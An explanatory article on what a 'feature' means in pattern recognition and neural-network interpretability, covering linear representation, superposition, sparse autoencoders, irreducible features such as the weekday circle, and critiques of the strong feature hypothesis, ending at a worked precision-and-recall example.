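# What a feature is in a neural network, and how claims about features can be checked

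## Features as measurements in pattern recognition, and the parts of a neural network

In machine learning, a feature is a property of the data that a system uses to carry out its task. In pattern recognition, the field that builds programs to sort images, sounds and texts into categories, a designer chooses the features and writes the procedure that measures them. In interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks after training, researchers look for features that nobody specified, usually a single unit of the network or a particular combination of units. Claims about a feature that researchers believe they have found need different evidence from claims about one that a designer chose to measure.

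Duda, Hart and Stork introduce the older use of "feature" with an imaginary fish-packing plant that wants to separate sea bass from salmon. A camera photographs each fish, and software separates the fish from the background. A feature extractor then reduces the image to a few numbers by "measuring certain 'features' or 'properties'", and a classifier uses those numbers to decide the species. Sea bass are generally longer than salmon, so the designer first measures some sample fish and chooses a length above which the program will call a fish a sea bass. This works poorly because the two species' lengths overlap too much for any cutoff to separate them. The lightness of the scales works much better, provided the designer keeps the lighting constant, and lightness combined with width works better still. With these two measurements, each fish is a point on a plane, and the classifier divides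 the plane with a line. The pair of measurements for each fish is a feature vector, which MathWorld's *Feature Vector* defines as an "ordered collection of measurements".

Length, in this example, is a named property that everyone at the plant understands, and the camera and its software measure it. The measurement has a scale, so one fish can be twice as long as another. Anyone who doubts the extractor can take a fish off the belt and measure it with a ruler. This checks whether the program measures length correctly, but not whether length is useful for sorting fish.

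Choosing what to measure took skill. *Features*, a page of course notes at Princeton, gives the example of telling a printed "D" from an "O" by the straightness of the left side, which a program can compute as the ratio of the straight-line distance to the arc length. The notes call the design of a good set of features "more of an art than a science". The choice also depends on the task. Sorting fish by sex or by damage might require quite different measurements of the same photographs.

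### A definition of uncertain origin

Many web pages define a feature as "an individual measurable property or characteristic of a phenomenon", though the wording varies. The Next Web's *Feature (Machine Learning)*, for instance, has "measurable heuristic property". Reference pages commonly credit the sentence to Bishop's *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning* (2006), a standard textbook, but Bishop introduces the term differently. His opening chapter describes programs that read handwritten digits. Each digit is an image of 28 × 28 pixels, and so a list of 784 numbers. Before learning begins, the designer usually transforms these numbers into new variables that make the problem easier, for example by shifting and rescaling every digit to fit a box of fixed size. Bishop notes that this stage is sometimes called feature extraction. His other example is face detection in video, where the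 average brightness of a rectangle of pixels is useful and quick to compute. The popular sentence does not appear in this passage, so it is safer to treat it as common usage than as Bishop's definition.

The two formulations also differ in substance. A "measurable property of a phenomenon" exists before anyone measures it, as the length of a fish does. A new variable in Bishop's sense can be anything a program can calculate from the old ones, even if it doesn't correspond to anything with a name. *Steps Towards a Theory of Visual Information* (2011) goes further and counts "any deterministic function of the data" as a feature. By that standard, every number inside a neural network is a feature of its input, so the word doesn't distinguish some of those numbers from others.

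### From chosen features to learned ones

A neural network is a program made of many simple units arranged in layers, with adjustable numbers, called weights, on the connections between them. To build a fish sorter this way, the designer supplies photographs labeled with the correct species and feeds in the raw pixels. A training procedure compares the network's answer with the correct one, calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. It repeats this many times. The designer does not choose measurements such as length or lightness. The earlier layers still act as a feature extractor, because the last layer sorts the fish using the numbers they compute, but training determines what those numbers are.

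A unit deep in a neural network is a measuring instrument whose weights a researcher can read exactly, but its output, unlike the length of a fish, has no name or standard scale. If the unit outputs 3.7 for a given photograph, no one knows what the 3.7 measures. Even the size of the number is partly arbitrary. In many networks, one can double all the weights leading into a unit (and its bias, a constant that the unit adds) and halve the weights leading out without changing the network's behaviour. Bishop notes a related ambiguity in networks with one hidden layer, meaning one layer between input and output. With M hidden units of a suitable type, M! × 2^M settings of the weights compute the same function and differ only in the order and signs of the units. For ten units, that is about 3.7 billion equivalent networks.

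Researchers found early on that some units respond to things a person can recognise. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, traces the finding to Hinton's 1986 work, in which a small network learned units that encoded interpretable properties of the concepts it processed. In 2014 Zeiler and Fergus visualised the inside of AlexNet, an image classifier, and found that its early layers detected edges while deeper layers responded to more complex patterns. Other researchers later found units in networks that process text that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line length, although nobody had explicitly trained the networks to do so. It was natural to call such things features too.

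The word "feature" then came to have two meanings. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) observe in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers sometimes use it for a component inside the network and sometimes for a property of the input, such as a curve in an image or the positive sentiment of a sentence. Separate terms avoid the confusion. An *input property* is a property of the input that someone can state, and in principle measure, without looking inside the network. A *learned feature* is a unit of representation that someone claims the network has. Which units qualify depends on the definition used.

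### Activations, neurons and directions

The basic unit of a network is the neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and its bias, and passes the total through a simple function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose a neuron has weights 2 and −1 and a bias of 1. If its inputs are 3 and 4, it computes 6 − 4 + 1 = 3 and outputs 3. If the second input rises to 9, the total is −2 and the output is 0.

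An *activation* is the list of numbers that a whole layer produces for a given input. Language models break text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each layer produces one such list for every token. In Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, the list has 2,304 numbers. Almost all current language models are transformers, a design in which each list is a running total. Each layer contains an attention module, which brings in information from other tokens, and a block of neurons called a multilayer perceptron, which works on each token separately. Both add their output to the total from the previous layer. Researchers call this running total the residual stream and often look for learned features there.

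A list of n numbers is also a point in a space of n dimensions, and much of interpretability relies on this picture. A *direction* is a fixed vector in that space. To measure how far an activation extends along a direction, one multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products. For the activation (3, 4) and the direction (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, the result is 1.8 + 3.2 = 5. Reading a single neuron is a special case, since the first neuron's value is how far the activation extends along the direction (1, 0).

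Whether single neurons deserve special attention depends on where they are in the network. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) illustrate this in *Toy Models of Superposition* with word embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent words. If we multiply every embedding by an invertible matrix and adjust the next set of weights to undo the multiplication, the model behaves identically but the embeddings have different coordinates. There is therefore no reason to expect the original coordinates to be meaningful individually. This argument fails for a layer that applies ReLU to each number separately, because the function acts on those specific coordinates. Elhage and colleagues call such coordinates a privileged basis and reserve the word "neuron" for them. A privileged basis makes it reasonable to ask what each neuron responds to, but the answer may not be simple.

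Some neurons are easy to interpret. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a neuron is strongly active whenever the current word is "blue" and close to zero otherwise, and changing its value moves the model's output towards or away from blue things. But many neurons respond strongly to several things that seem unrelated to a human reader. These neurons are called *polysemantic*, though Barez and colleagues' definition also requires that changing the neuron affect the model's behaviour in relation to each of the unrelated concepts. According to Elhage and colleagues, neurons that match a single clean feature seem to be rare in large language models. Listing a model's neurons is therefore unlikely to give a list of the features it has learned, so most researchers have turned to directions instead.

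### Linear representation and superposition

The idea that directions are the right place to look is the *linear representation hypothesis*. It holds that a learned feature corresponds to a fixed direction, and that an activation is a weighted sum of the directions of whatever features are present:

x ≈ a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

Here x is the activation, each f is a direction, and each a is the strength of one feature on this input. The best-known illustration comes from word embeddings, where subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen", as though gender were a direction. The hypothesis concerns only the step from features to activation. As Elhage and colleagues stress, the features are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input, and the computation by which a network detects a dog in a photograph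 may be complicated.

Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which directions are the best description of every concept, from a weak version, in which they suit only some concepts. The evidence supports the weak version reasonably well. Probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a property of the input from activations, work for a wide range of properties, and adding a single direction to the activations while a model runs can change its behaviour in a targeted way. Counterexamples include features that interact nonlinearly and features spread across several interacting subspaces. Barez and colleagues regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and the evidence they review does not justify a stronger conclusion.

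If features are directions, a network does not need a separate neuron for each one. *Superposition* is the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have neurons (or, more generally, dimensions) by using directions that overlap slightly. This is possible because, although a space of n dimensions has at most n directions at right angles to one another, the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with n. Superposition would also explain polysemantic neurons, since each neuron's axis would partly align with many of the overlapping directions.

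When the directions of two features overlap, one feature can produce a false reading of the other, called interference. Suppose the two directions have length 1 and a dot product of 0.1, which puts them about 84 degrees apart. When only the second feature is present, at strength 4, reading along the first direction gives 0.4. A neuron that reads along the first direction with a bias of −0.5 removes this interference, because ReLU turns the negative result, −0.1, into zero. When only the first feature is present, at strength 4, the neuron still outputs 3.5. Such filtering works best when few features are present at once, because the small false readings otherwise add up. Superposition is therefore more plausible for sparse features, meaning those absent from most inputs. If two features each occur independently on one input in a hundred, they occur together on only one in ten thousand.

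Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in small networks trained on synthetic data, but its extent in large language models is still unsettled. Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, since Lecomte and colleagues found in 2024 that neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough of them to give each feature its own. Barez and colleagues, who cite this finding, add that the standard tools for separating superposed features can yield interpretable results even without superposition, so such results are weak evidence for it.

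### The sparse autoencoder

The most widely used of those tools is the *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, a small, separate network trained to rebuild each activation of the network under study from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. In the 1990s Olshausen and Field used the same approach to decompose photographs of natural scenes into sums of a few basic patterns, and found that the patterns resembled what cells in the primary visual cortex respond to.

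The first half, the encoder, turns an activation x of n numbers into a longer list z of m numbers:

z = ReLU(Ex + b)

E is a table of weights and b a list of biases. Each entry of z is the value of one *latent*, and the ReLU sets many of the entries to zero. The second half, the decoder, uses z to rebuild the activation:

x̂ = Dz + c = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + c

Each column of D is the direction d belonging to one latent, and c is a constant offset. The result has the same form as the linear representation hypothesis, with latents in place of the unknown features. A latent is therefore a candidate for a learned feature, but showing that it is one requires further evidence.

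Training adjusts E, b, D and c to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average over a large collection of activations:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty equal to the sum of the values in z, weighted by a number λ that the experimenter chooses. The penalty uses the sum instead of the number of active latents because a slight change in a value changes the sum but not that number, and training needs this change to determine which way to adjust the values. However, halving every value in z and doubling the length of every direction in D would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Experimenters usually prevent this by fixing the length of every direction at 1.

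A made-up case with three numbers per activation and four latents shows what the loss does. Let the directions be d₁ = (0.6, 0.8, 0), d₂ = (0, 0.6, 0.8), d₃ = (0.8, 0, 0.6) and d₄ = (0, 1, 0), let the offset c be zero, and take the activation x = (3.1, 5.4, 2.0). Suppose the encoder's totals before the ReLU are 5, 2.5, −1.2 and −0.4. The ReLU removes the last two, which leaves z = (5, 2.5, 0, 0), and the decoder computes

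x̂ = 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 2.5 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4, 0) + (0, 1.5, 2) = (3, 5.5, 2).

The two latents' contributions add up to within 0.1 of every number in the activation. Reading x̂ along d₁ gives 6.2 instead of 5 because d₁ and d₂ overlap, so the encoder's weights and biases have to correct for the overlap to find the right values.

The same activation also has an exact reconstruction, which uses all four latents with the values 2.5, 1, 2 and 2.8. Which of the two descriptions has the lower loss depends on λ:

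| Values of the four latents | Squared error | Sum of values | Loss at λ = 0.1 | Loss at λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 2.5, 0, 0 | 0.02 | 7.5 | 0.77 | 0.095 |
| 2.5, 1, 2, 2.8 | 0 | 8.3 | 0.83 | 0.083 |

The same activation is described with two latents under the heavier penalty and four under the lighter one, so the experimenter's choice of penalty affects which latents appear to be present.

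The penalty also makes the autoencoder systematically underestimate how strongly its latents are active. If a single latent with a direction of length 1 should have the value a, the loss is lowest at a − λ/2. Several later designs avoid this shrinkage. A TopK autoencoder, for example, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest values for each activation. A JumpReLU autoencoder learns a separate threshold for each latent and leaves values above it unchanged.

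Real dictionaries are far larger. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on activations from the middle of Gemma-2-2B. Each had 73,728 latents, 32 for every number in the activation. They used 500 million tokens of web text and tried settings with between 80 and 320 latents active at a time. At 160, about one latent in 460 is active on a typical token. Nobody can check so many latents by hand, so people who work with autoencoders rely heavily on summary scores.

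### Explained variance

The most common score for the quality of a reconstruction is *explained variance*. Korznikov and colleagues define it as

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) ÷ (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

where x̄ is the mean of all the activations. The denominator measures how widely the activations spread around their mean, and the numerator how much of that spread the reconstruction fails to capture. If the squared distance from the mean averages 12 and the squared error averages 3, the explained variance is 1 − 3/12 = 0.75. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and an autoencoder that returned the mean activation every time would score 0.

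Explained variance is easy to compute and needs no human judgement, so it is convenient for comparing autoencoders. However, its formula uses only the activation and its reconstruction, not the individual latents. In the example with four latents, the exact description would score slightly higher than the two-latent one, even if the network under study had produced the activation from two features, with directions d₁ and d₂, and a little noise.

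## What "feature" means when a network learns it

We need a way to count features before we can say that a network produced an activation from two of them, and researchers count them differently. In his informal note *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), Olah calls a satisfying definition "surprisingly hard" to give and goes through four candidates without settling on one. Other researchers have proposed more. The choice of definition matters because two people can agree about every number in a network and still disagree about which features it has.

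### Any function of the input

The broadest candidate definition counts any function of the input as a feature, as *Steps Towards a Theory of Visual Information* does for data in general. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) starts from a version of this definition, in which a feature is a function that assigns one or more numbers to each input in some set. The feature is active on the inputs in that set. One of the paper's examples maps each whole-number token to its value, so it gives 7 for the token "7" and is inactive on "cat".

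Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define features inside the network just as broadly. They call any subspace of a layer's activations a feature, meaning any line, plane or higher-dimensional equivalent through the origin. The activations may first go through a transformation, such as an autoencoder's encoder. Showing that a given subspace means anything requires separate evidence.

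Olah objects that if any function counts as a feature, so does any mixture of features. A function that adds the output of a car detector to the output of a cat detector would qualify just as much as either detector, although "car" seems to pick out something important about an image and the sum seems arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues make the same objection and add that features such as "car" seem to form reliably across models. The broad definition also leaves almost nothing to check, since every number in the network qualifies. That suits Joshi and colleagues, who want researchers to argue for each further claim. But it makes counting features pointless, because even a plane contains infinitely many directions.

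### Properties that people can name

A feature can be defined as a meaningful property of the input that someone can put into words and that the network encodes as a direction. Olah calls this the easy answer, and his examples are neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that respond to curves or to cars. The definition is still common. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), a survey, describes features as directions that correspond to interpretable concepts. This is also the easiest of the candidate definitions to test, at least in principle. People can label images by whether they contain cars, without looking inside the network, and then compare the labels with how far each image's activation extends along the proposed direction.

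The definition excludes anything people do not understand. Elhage and colleagues imagine that AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins, has discovered a chemical structure unknown to chemists. It would be odd to say that the network lacked this feature until a chemist named it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes a possible real case. Changes to an image too small for a person to see can make a classifier give the wrong answer, and some researchers think these changes exploit patterns that are informative to the network but meaningless to people.

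The definition is also vague. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025), a theoretical paper on how small networks learn, notes that definitions in interpretability generally lack a precise mathematical form. Deep learning theory has a precise alternative based on the neural tangent kernel, a function that measures, for any two inputs, how strongly a small training step on one would affect the network's output on the other. Theorists say that a network is learning features when this kernel changes during training. However, a change in the kernel does not show what the network has learned to recognise.

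### Units that do not divide further

Olah prefers to define features as whatever "independent units" a representation breaks down into. Bereska and Gavves, in their review of the field, similarly define them as fundamental units that "cannot be further decomposed into simpler independent factors". *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a later survey, also calls the feature the fundamental unit of a network's representations. By this definition, a feature doesn't have to match a human concept, and the sum of "car" and "cat" is not a feature because it splits into two parts.

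"Independent" has more than one meaning here. Elhage and colleagues ask that the meaning of one feature not depend on the values of the others. Two features can also be statistically independent, so that knowing whether one is present doesn't help predict whether the other is. "Furry" and "four-legged" are independent in the first sense but not the second, since furry things often have four legs.

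A deeper problem is that the definition assumes there is one right set of units. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) notes that the features sparse autoencoders find are not a unique decomposition of a model's activity. Mathematicians can prove uniqueness under certain conditions, but without a proof, researchers would have to show that no other set of units does as well. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* also disputes the assumption that the features a model computes with must form a dictionary for its activations. For example, a network might use "red", "cube" and "red cube" at different points in its computation. If "red" and "cube" already add up to the whole activation, adding "red cube" would count the same thing twice.

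Elhage and colleagues define a feature as a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. This definition doesn't rely on independence. Curve detectors qualify because they appear repeatedly in image classifiers. If a small network has a neuron that responds to both cats and cars, the hope is that a larger one would have a neuron for each. The definition allows for features that people do not understand and probably excludes arbitrary mixtures.

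Elhage and colleagues concede that it is "slightly circular" to define a feature as a property that a large enough network would give its own neuron. The natural test of whether a network is large enough is whether it has a neuron for every feature, which already requires a list of features. One could train ever larger networks and see which properties get their own neuron, but the answer might keep changing. A larger network could have neurons for greyhounds and terriers instead of one for dogs, so "dog" would no longer be a feature. Elhage and colleagues wrote *Toy Models of Superposition* with this definition in mind, but say they are not very attached to it and think it important not to fix on a definition too early.

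### Irreducible features and the circle of weekdays

Engels and colleagues gave the idea of an indivisible unit a mathematical form. They allow a feature to have several dimensions, so that its value on each input is a point in a plane or a larger space, and they ask when such a feature is really a combination of simpler ones. It is reducible if some rotation and shift of the axes splits its coordinates into two groups, a and b, that meet either of two conditions:

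- The groups are statistically independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a) p(b). The latitude and longitude of a place name are their example, since together they form a two-dimensional feature that splits into two one-dimensional ones.
- The groups are never active together. A feature for breeds of dog that gives each breed its own axis splits in this way, because a dog of one breed is not also of another.

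A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift achieves either.

Real data rarely meet such conditions exactly. Even latitude and longitude are not quite independent, because land is unevenly distributed. Engels and colleagues therefore replaced the yes-or-no test with two scores. The separability index is the amount of information that one group of coordinates gives about the other, measured in the rotation that makes this amount smallest. The mixture index is the largest share of points that lie close to a straight line (or, in more dimensions, a flat surface). A high separability index and a low mixture index both suggest that a feature is irreducible.

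Seven equally common points at the corners of a regular heptagon are irreducible by both scores. Knowing a point's horizontal position narrows down its vertical position no matter how the axes are rotated, so the coordinates are not independent. No straight line passes through more than two corners, so the mixture index is only about 2/7. Language models represent the days of the week in roughly this way.

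Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find such features. They expected an autoencoder to cover an irreducible plane with many latents pointing in slightly different directions, because using the same two latents for every point would keep both active and incur a larger penalty. So they grouped latents with similar directions, reconstructed the activations from one group at a time, and looked at the results. In GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, they found the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each arranged in order around a circle. These groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th respectively out of 1,000 on the two scores combined. The circles of days and months also appeared in Mistral 7B, a more capable model.

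A model may have a circle in its activations without using it. To test whether models use the circle, Engels and colleagues asked questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly, and Meta's Llama 3 8B answered 29. On similar questions about months, they answered 125 and 143 of 144 correctly. GPT-2 also has the circle, but it answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, about as many as it would by guessing.

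In the two models that could do the task, the researchers then replaced one day's position on the circle with another's, and set the rest of the activation to its average over all the questions. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. They also moved the activation to points inside and outside the circle, and found that Mistral's answer depended on the angle. The circle was continuous as well as ordered, since "very early on Tuesday" fell on the side of Tuesday nearer to Monday.

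Engels and colleagues fitted a plane directly to Mistral's weekday activations at layer 8 and compared it with the plane from the autoencoder. They measured how far intervening on each plane moved the model towards the substituted day, with more negative scores meaning a stronger shift. At layer 8 the fitted plane did slightly better, scoring −2.58 against −2.01. When they used the same two planes at layer 6, the fitted one had almost no effect (0.03), while the autoencoder's still scored −2.32. They take this as a hint that the autoencoder had found something truer to the model, or at least more robust.

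These experiments are good evidence that some features need more than one dimension, and that a single latent can be the wrong unit. They are weaker support for irreducibility as a general definition. The condition is purely statistical, so whether a feature meets it can depend on the text tested. If nearly every red object in a set of images were a cube, the test could fail to separate colour from shape even if the network computed them separately. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions do not refer to interventions, and that the relaxed scores give a degree of reducibility that may be subjective. They also found few interpretable multi-dimensional features besides the circles, and do not know whether others are rare or their method missed them.

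### Primitives of the network's algorithm

Olah compares understanding a network to reverse engineering a compiled computer program, which no longer contains the names of its variables. In his analogy, activations correspond to the program's memory, and neurons or directions correspond to its variables. This suggests that features are the computational primitives of the network's algorithm, meaning the quantities it operates on. Interpretability researchers often describe features this way.

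To check such a claim, we need to know the algorithm, and there may be no single clean one. Work on small networks trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks, shows that checking every input may not be enough to identify the steps. Researchers first checked one network's block of neurons on every possible input and concluded that it multiplied sines and cosines, but they did not explain how. One of them then proposed that the neurons did so by approximating quadratic functions with straight pieces. A later analysis found that the neurons were approximating an integral instead.

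A simpler example shows why one network can seem to have several sets of primitives. Suppose a network has to name the kind of object in pictures of red cubes, red eggs, blue cubes and blue eggs. One layer produces two numbers. The first is 1 for red and −1 for blue, and the second is 1 for a cube and −1 for an egg. A red cube therefore gives the activation (1, 1) and a blue egg gives (−1, −1). The layer seems to represent only two features, colour and shape.

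The layer can also be described as having four features, one for each kind of object, with the red-cube feature pointing in the direction (1, 1). A sparse autoencoder would have a lower loss with this description. Its latents cannot be negative, so it needs separate latents for red, blue, cube and egg to describe colour and shape. Two of these are active on each picture, each with the value 1, for a sum of 2. With a latent for each kind of object, only one is active, with the value √2, or about 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation exactly, so their losses differ only because of these sums.

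The next layer may not show which description is right. Suppose it scores the answer "red cube" by adding the colour and shape numbers. That sum is also, apart from a constant factor, the reading along the red-cube direction, so someone who knew every weight could still describe the network as using two features, colour and shape, or one, red cube.

A third description has one feature per picture. Real pictures of red cubes would differ a little in texture or translucence, and so would their activations. With twenty pictures, a dictionary of twenty latents could give each activation its own direction and reconstruct it exactly. No exact reconstruction has a smaller penalty, because the values attached to directions of length 1 must sum to at least the length of the activation.

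Each description has its uses. A list of twenty pictures can't be used to predict how the network will treat a twenty-first, but a list may be the right description of facts that a network has memorised, such as the birthdays of celebrities. Four kinds of object are convenient for testing, because if the network treats all red cubes alike, and likewise for the other kinds, a tester can check four cases instead of every picture. Colour and shape give the most compact description, and the one most likely to extend to new objects, provided that the network computes with them.

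### Prediction and intervention

Barez and colleagues define a feature by the evidence for it. A feature associated with a concept is a geometric structure in the space of activations that predicts the presence or expression of the concept and is causally relevant to it. The structure may be a direction, or something curved such as a circle. A concept is a distinct unit of information that one can recognise again in different contexts. It may be as familiar as "the colour red", but people need not have a word for it. (In the same chapter, though, they also describe a feature as a representation of a "human-interpretable" concept, which is narrower.)

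*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) reports a similar pair of conditions from the philosopher Timo Freiesleben. A part of a model represents a concept only if it is active when the input contains an instance of the concept, and manipulating it changes the role the concept plays in the model's prediction.

Researchers can carry out both tests without knowing the network's algorithm or imagining a larger network. They need examples with and without the concept, and a way to change the activation and observe the result. The weekday circle in Mistral passes both tests. GPT-2's circle passes the first, but GPT-2 fails at calendar arithmetic, so this task can't show whether its circle passes the second.

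More than one structure can meet this definition for the same concept. If one direction predicts a concept and affects the model's behaviour, a direction tilted slightly away from it will usually do both too. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal. Researchers have found a direction that steers a language model towards or away from refusing requests, but the model may also represent refusal in other layers and other forms. Passing both tests therefore shows that a structure is a feature for its concept, but not that it is the only one or everything the model uses for that concept.

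### What remains of the classical meaning

Bereska and Gavves also write that, in systems that reason with abstractions, features are better understood as "any measurable property or characteristic of a phenomenon". They cite Olah's note, but the phrase does not appear there, and none of Olah's four candidate definitions mentions measurement. The wording closely matches the popular definition from ordinary machine learning. It is also hard to reconcile with their own definition of a feature as an indivisible unit, since the sum of "car" and "cat" is as measurable as either part.

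Some of the classical meaning carries over to learned features. Like the length of a fish, a learned feature has a value for each input. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026), a paper on how networks lose old abilities as they learn new ones, calls this value the feature activation and describes it as a number measuring how strongly a pattern is present in the input. An activation can extend twice as far along a direction on one input as on another. It is less clear whether the first input then contains twice as much of anything, because the irony in a sentence, unlike the length of a fish, has no independent unit of measurement.

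Two other parts of the meaning are lost when a network learns the feature. Length had a name before the fish sorter measured it, but interpretability researchers start with a measurement and look for a property that would explain it. They also have no independent way to measure that property, as a ruler measures length, because the pattern a latent supposedly measures may have no description apart from the latent itself.

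The two senses of "feature" that Williams and colleagues distinguish correspond to what philosophers call the vehicle of a representation (the thing inside the system) and its content (what it is about). Whether a language model represents causes in the world or only patterns among words, for instance, is a question about content. Whether the model's representations are neurons, directions or something else is a question about vehicles. Answering one question does not answer the other, and what ties a particular vehicle to a particular content is a further problem.

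### The strong feature hypothesis

Much work on sparse autoencoders proceeded as though these questions would have convenient answers. Lewis Smith's *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024) sets out the assumptions behind this work and argues against them. Smith was on Google DeepMind's interpretability team but was giving his own views. He calls a direction in activation space an "atom" and uses "feature" for whatever the atom might represent.

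Smith attacks a hypothesis that combines two claims. The first is the strong linear representation hypothesis, that all or nearly all features are atoms. The second is the monosemanticity assumption, that each atom has one meaning, which a person can understand in isolation. If both were true, a large enough catalogue of atoms would describe everything the network computes, and people could make sure a model was safe by going through the catalogue. Smith accepts only the weak form of the linear representation hypothesis.

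One of his arguments is that it is easy to name apparently simple concepts, such as "dog", but hard to say why they are simple. "Dog" might be a single concept or a collection of breeds, and the same goes for "greyhound". If the world does not divide into simple concepts, a network has no such list to learn, and larger dictionaries may add entries without adding understanding. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes separately, with six atoms. A large enough autoencoder could instead learn nine latents, one for every coloured shape, like "red cube" in the earlier example. In the limit, an autoencoder could learn one latent for every data point.

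Smith also doubts that one can understand every atom by looking at the inputs that activate it. A program that repeats a step ten times, for example, needs a counter. The counter has a clear role but corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output, and someone who saw only its values on various inputs would struggle to work out its purpose. The inputs can also be misleading when an atom responds to something recognisable. In small language models, Smith found latents that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural in a particular kind of sentence, but many of them seemed to have a narrower meaning in the texts that activated them most strongly. He concludes that an atom's meaning lies in its use in the network and may differ between contexts.

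His most far-reaching argument, which comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that a system can behave as though it knows something without explicitly representing it. A chess player needs some representation of the board, but can know how a knight moves without looking up a written rule. If using any piece of knowledge meant first consulting a representation of it, using that representation would mean consulting another, and so on without end. Some knowledge must therefore be tacit, present only in how the system behaves, and a catalogue of atoms would leave it out. For example, the chess program AlphaZero may choose one move over another because of a long search through possible continuations, and the reason for that choice need not be stored in any single place in the system.

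One reply is that nobody believes the strong hypothesis, since Elhage and colleagues offered their definition tentatively. Smith grants that individual researchers may hold more careful views, but he argues that their methods depend on the strong hypothesis. Judging an autoencoder by the share of its latents that people can interpret makes sense only if the right latents would be interpretable.

Elhage and colleagues give a better reply by offering reasons to expect directions. A neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can pick out a feature in one step if the previous layer represents that feature as a direction. Other formats take more steps. A commenter on Smith's essay made the related point that when a network makes a decision by dividing its activations with a flat boundary, one direction is perpendicular to that boundary. These arguments explain why directions should be common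 but don't rule out other formats, so they support the weak hypothesis better than the strong one.

Another commenter doubted that anyone could test the claim. If a network used only atoms, but many of them had meanings that no person could grasp, current methods might not distinguish it from a network that did not use atoms at all. Smith replied that a structure that had a clear role in the computation but did not fit the format would count against the hypothesis, and he cited the circular features that Engels and colleagues had found. A defender can respond by widening "feature" to include planes. Engels and colleagues themselves say that their circles are linear in the sense that they lie in a low-dimensional subspace. This is reasonable, but each widening of the term makes the hypothesis harder to refute.

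The argument from tacit knowledge is harder to answer. It shows that a network must do some things without a further representation, but not how much it does this way, or whether any particular concept lacks a direction. We can find a worrying representation in a model as long as that one is explicit, but showing that a model contains nothing worrying would require everything relevant to be explicit, and Smith's argument gives good reason to doubt that. He draws the same distinction, and thinks that sparse autoencoders can be useful even if the strong hypothesis is false.

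In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that he should have been more confident and that "is wrong" would have made a better title. He said the view had been extremely widespread in interpretability but had become much less so, and that people now valued sparse autoencoders more for exploration than for finding a model's true variables. He still considers a weaker version more defensible, in which atoms are the network's main internal format and researchers keep an open mind about what the atoms mean, but he is sceptical of that too.

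Williams and colleagues question whether a network has one true decomposition. Biologists study organisms, organs, cells and molecules without assuming that only one of these levels is real, and they choose a level based on what they want to explain. When a larger autoencoder splits one latent into several narrower ones, researchers often take this as a sign that they have not yet found the right features. On this view, the split may be no more troubling than an organ being made of cells. Researchers would then judge a set of features by how well it helps them predict, explain and change what the network does.

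## Why there is no independent check

The designer of a fish sorter decides what a number measures, which part of the program produces it and what its units are, so they only have to check whether it is accurate, which they can do with a ruler. Researchers studying a latent from a sparse autoencoder do not know which input property it stands for, or whether it stands for one at all. They do not know whether the latent is the right unit to study, since the network may work with something larger or smaller. They also do not know how the latent's value relates to the property. A value of 4 instead of 2 might mean that the property is more pronounced, that the network has stronger evidence for it, or neither.

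Each of these questions is hard to settle without assuming answers to the others. For example, we need to know which property to measure before we can find out whether a latent's value rises with it, and we need some idea of what a whole feature responds to before we can show that a latent is only a fragment of it.

The evidence also tends to come from a single source, the network's activations. Researchers train the autoencoder on them, name a latent by reading the texts on which it is most active, and then score the name by how well it predicts the latent's activity. If they score it on new text, a good score shows that the name fits more than the examples that suggested it. But this is like checking the fish sorter's camera by describing its readings and testing the description on more readings from the same camera, without measuring any fish.

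### A latent that misses nine cases in ten

Suppose researchers run a language model on a million tokens, of which 10,000 belong to French passages, and count how often one latent is active:

| | French | Not French | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent active | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Latent inactive | 9,050 | 989,950 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

The latent's precision, the share of its firings that are on French tokens, is 950/1,000, or 95%. A latent that fired at random would have a precision of about 1%, so this one is clearly related to French. But its recall, the share of French tokens on which it fires, is only 950/10,000, or 9.5%.

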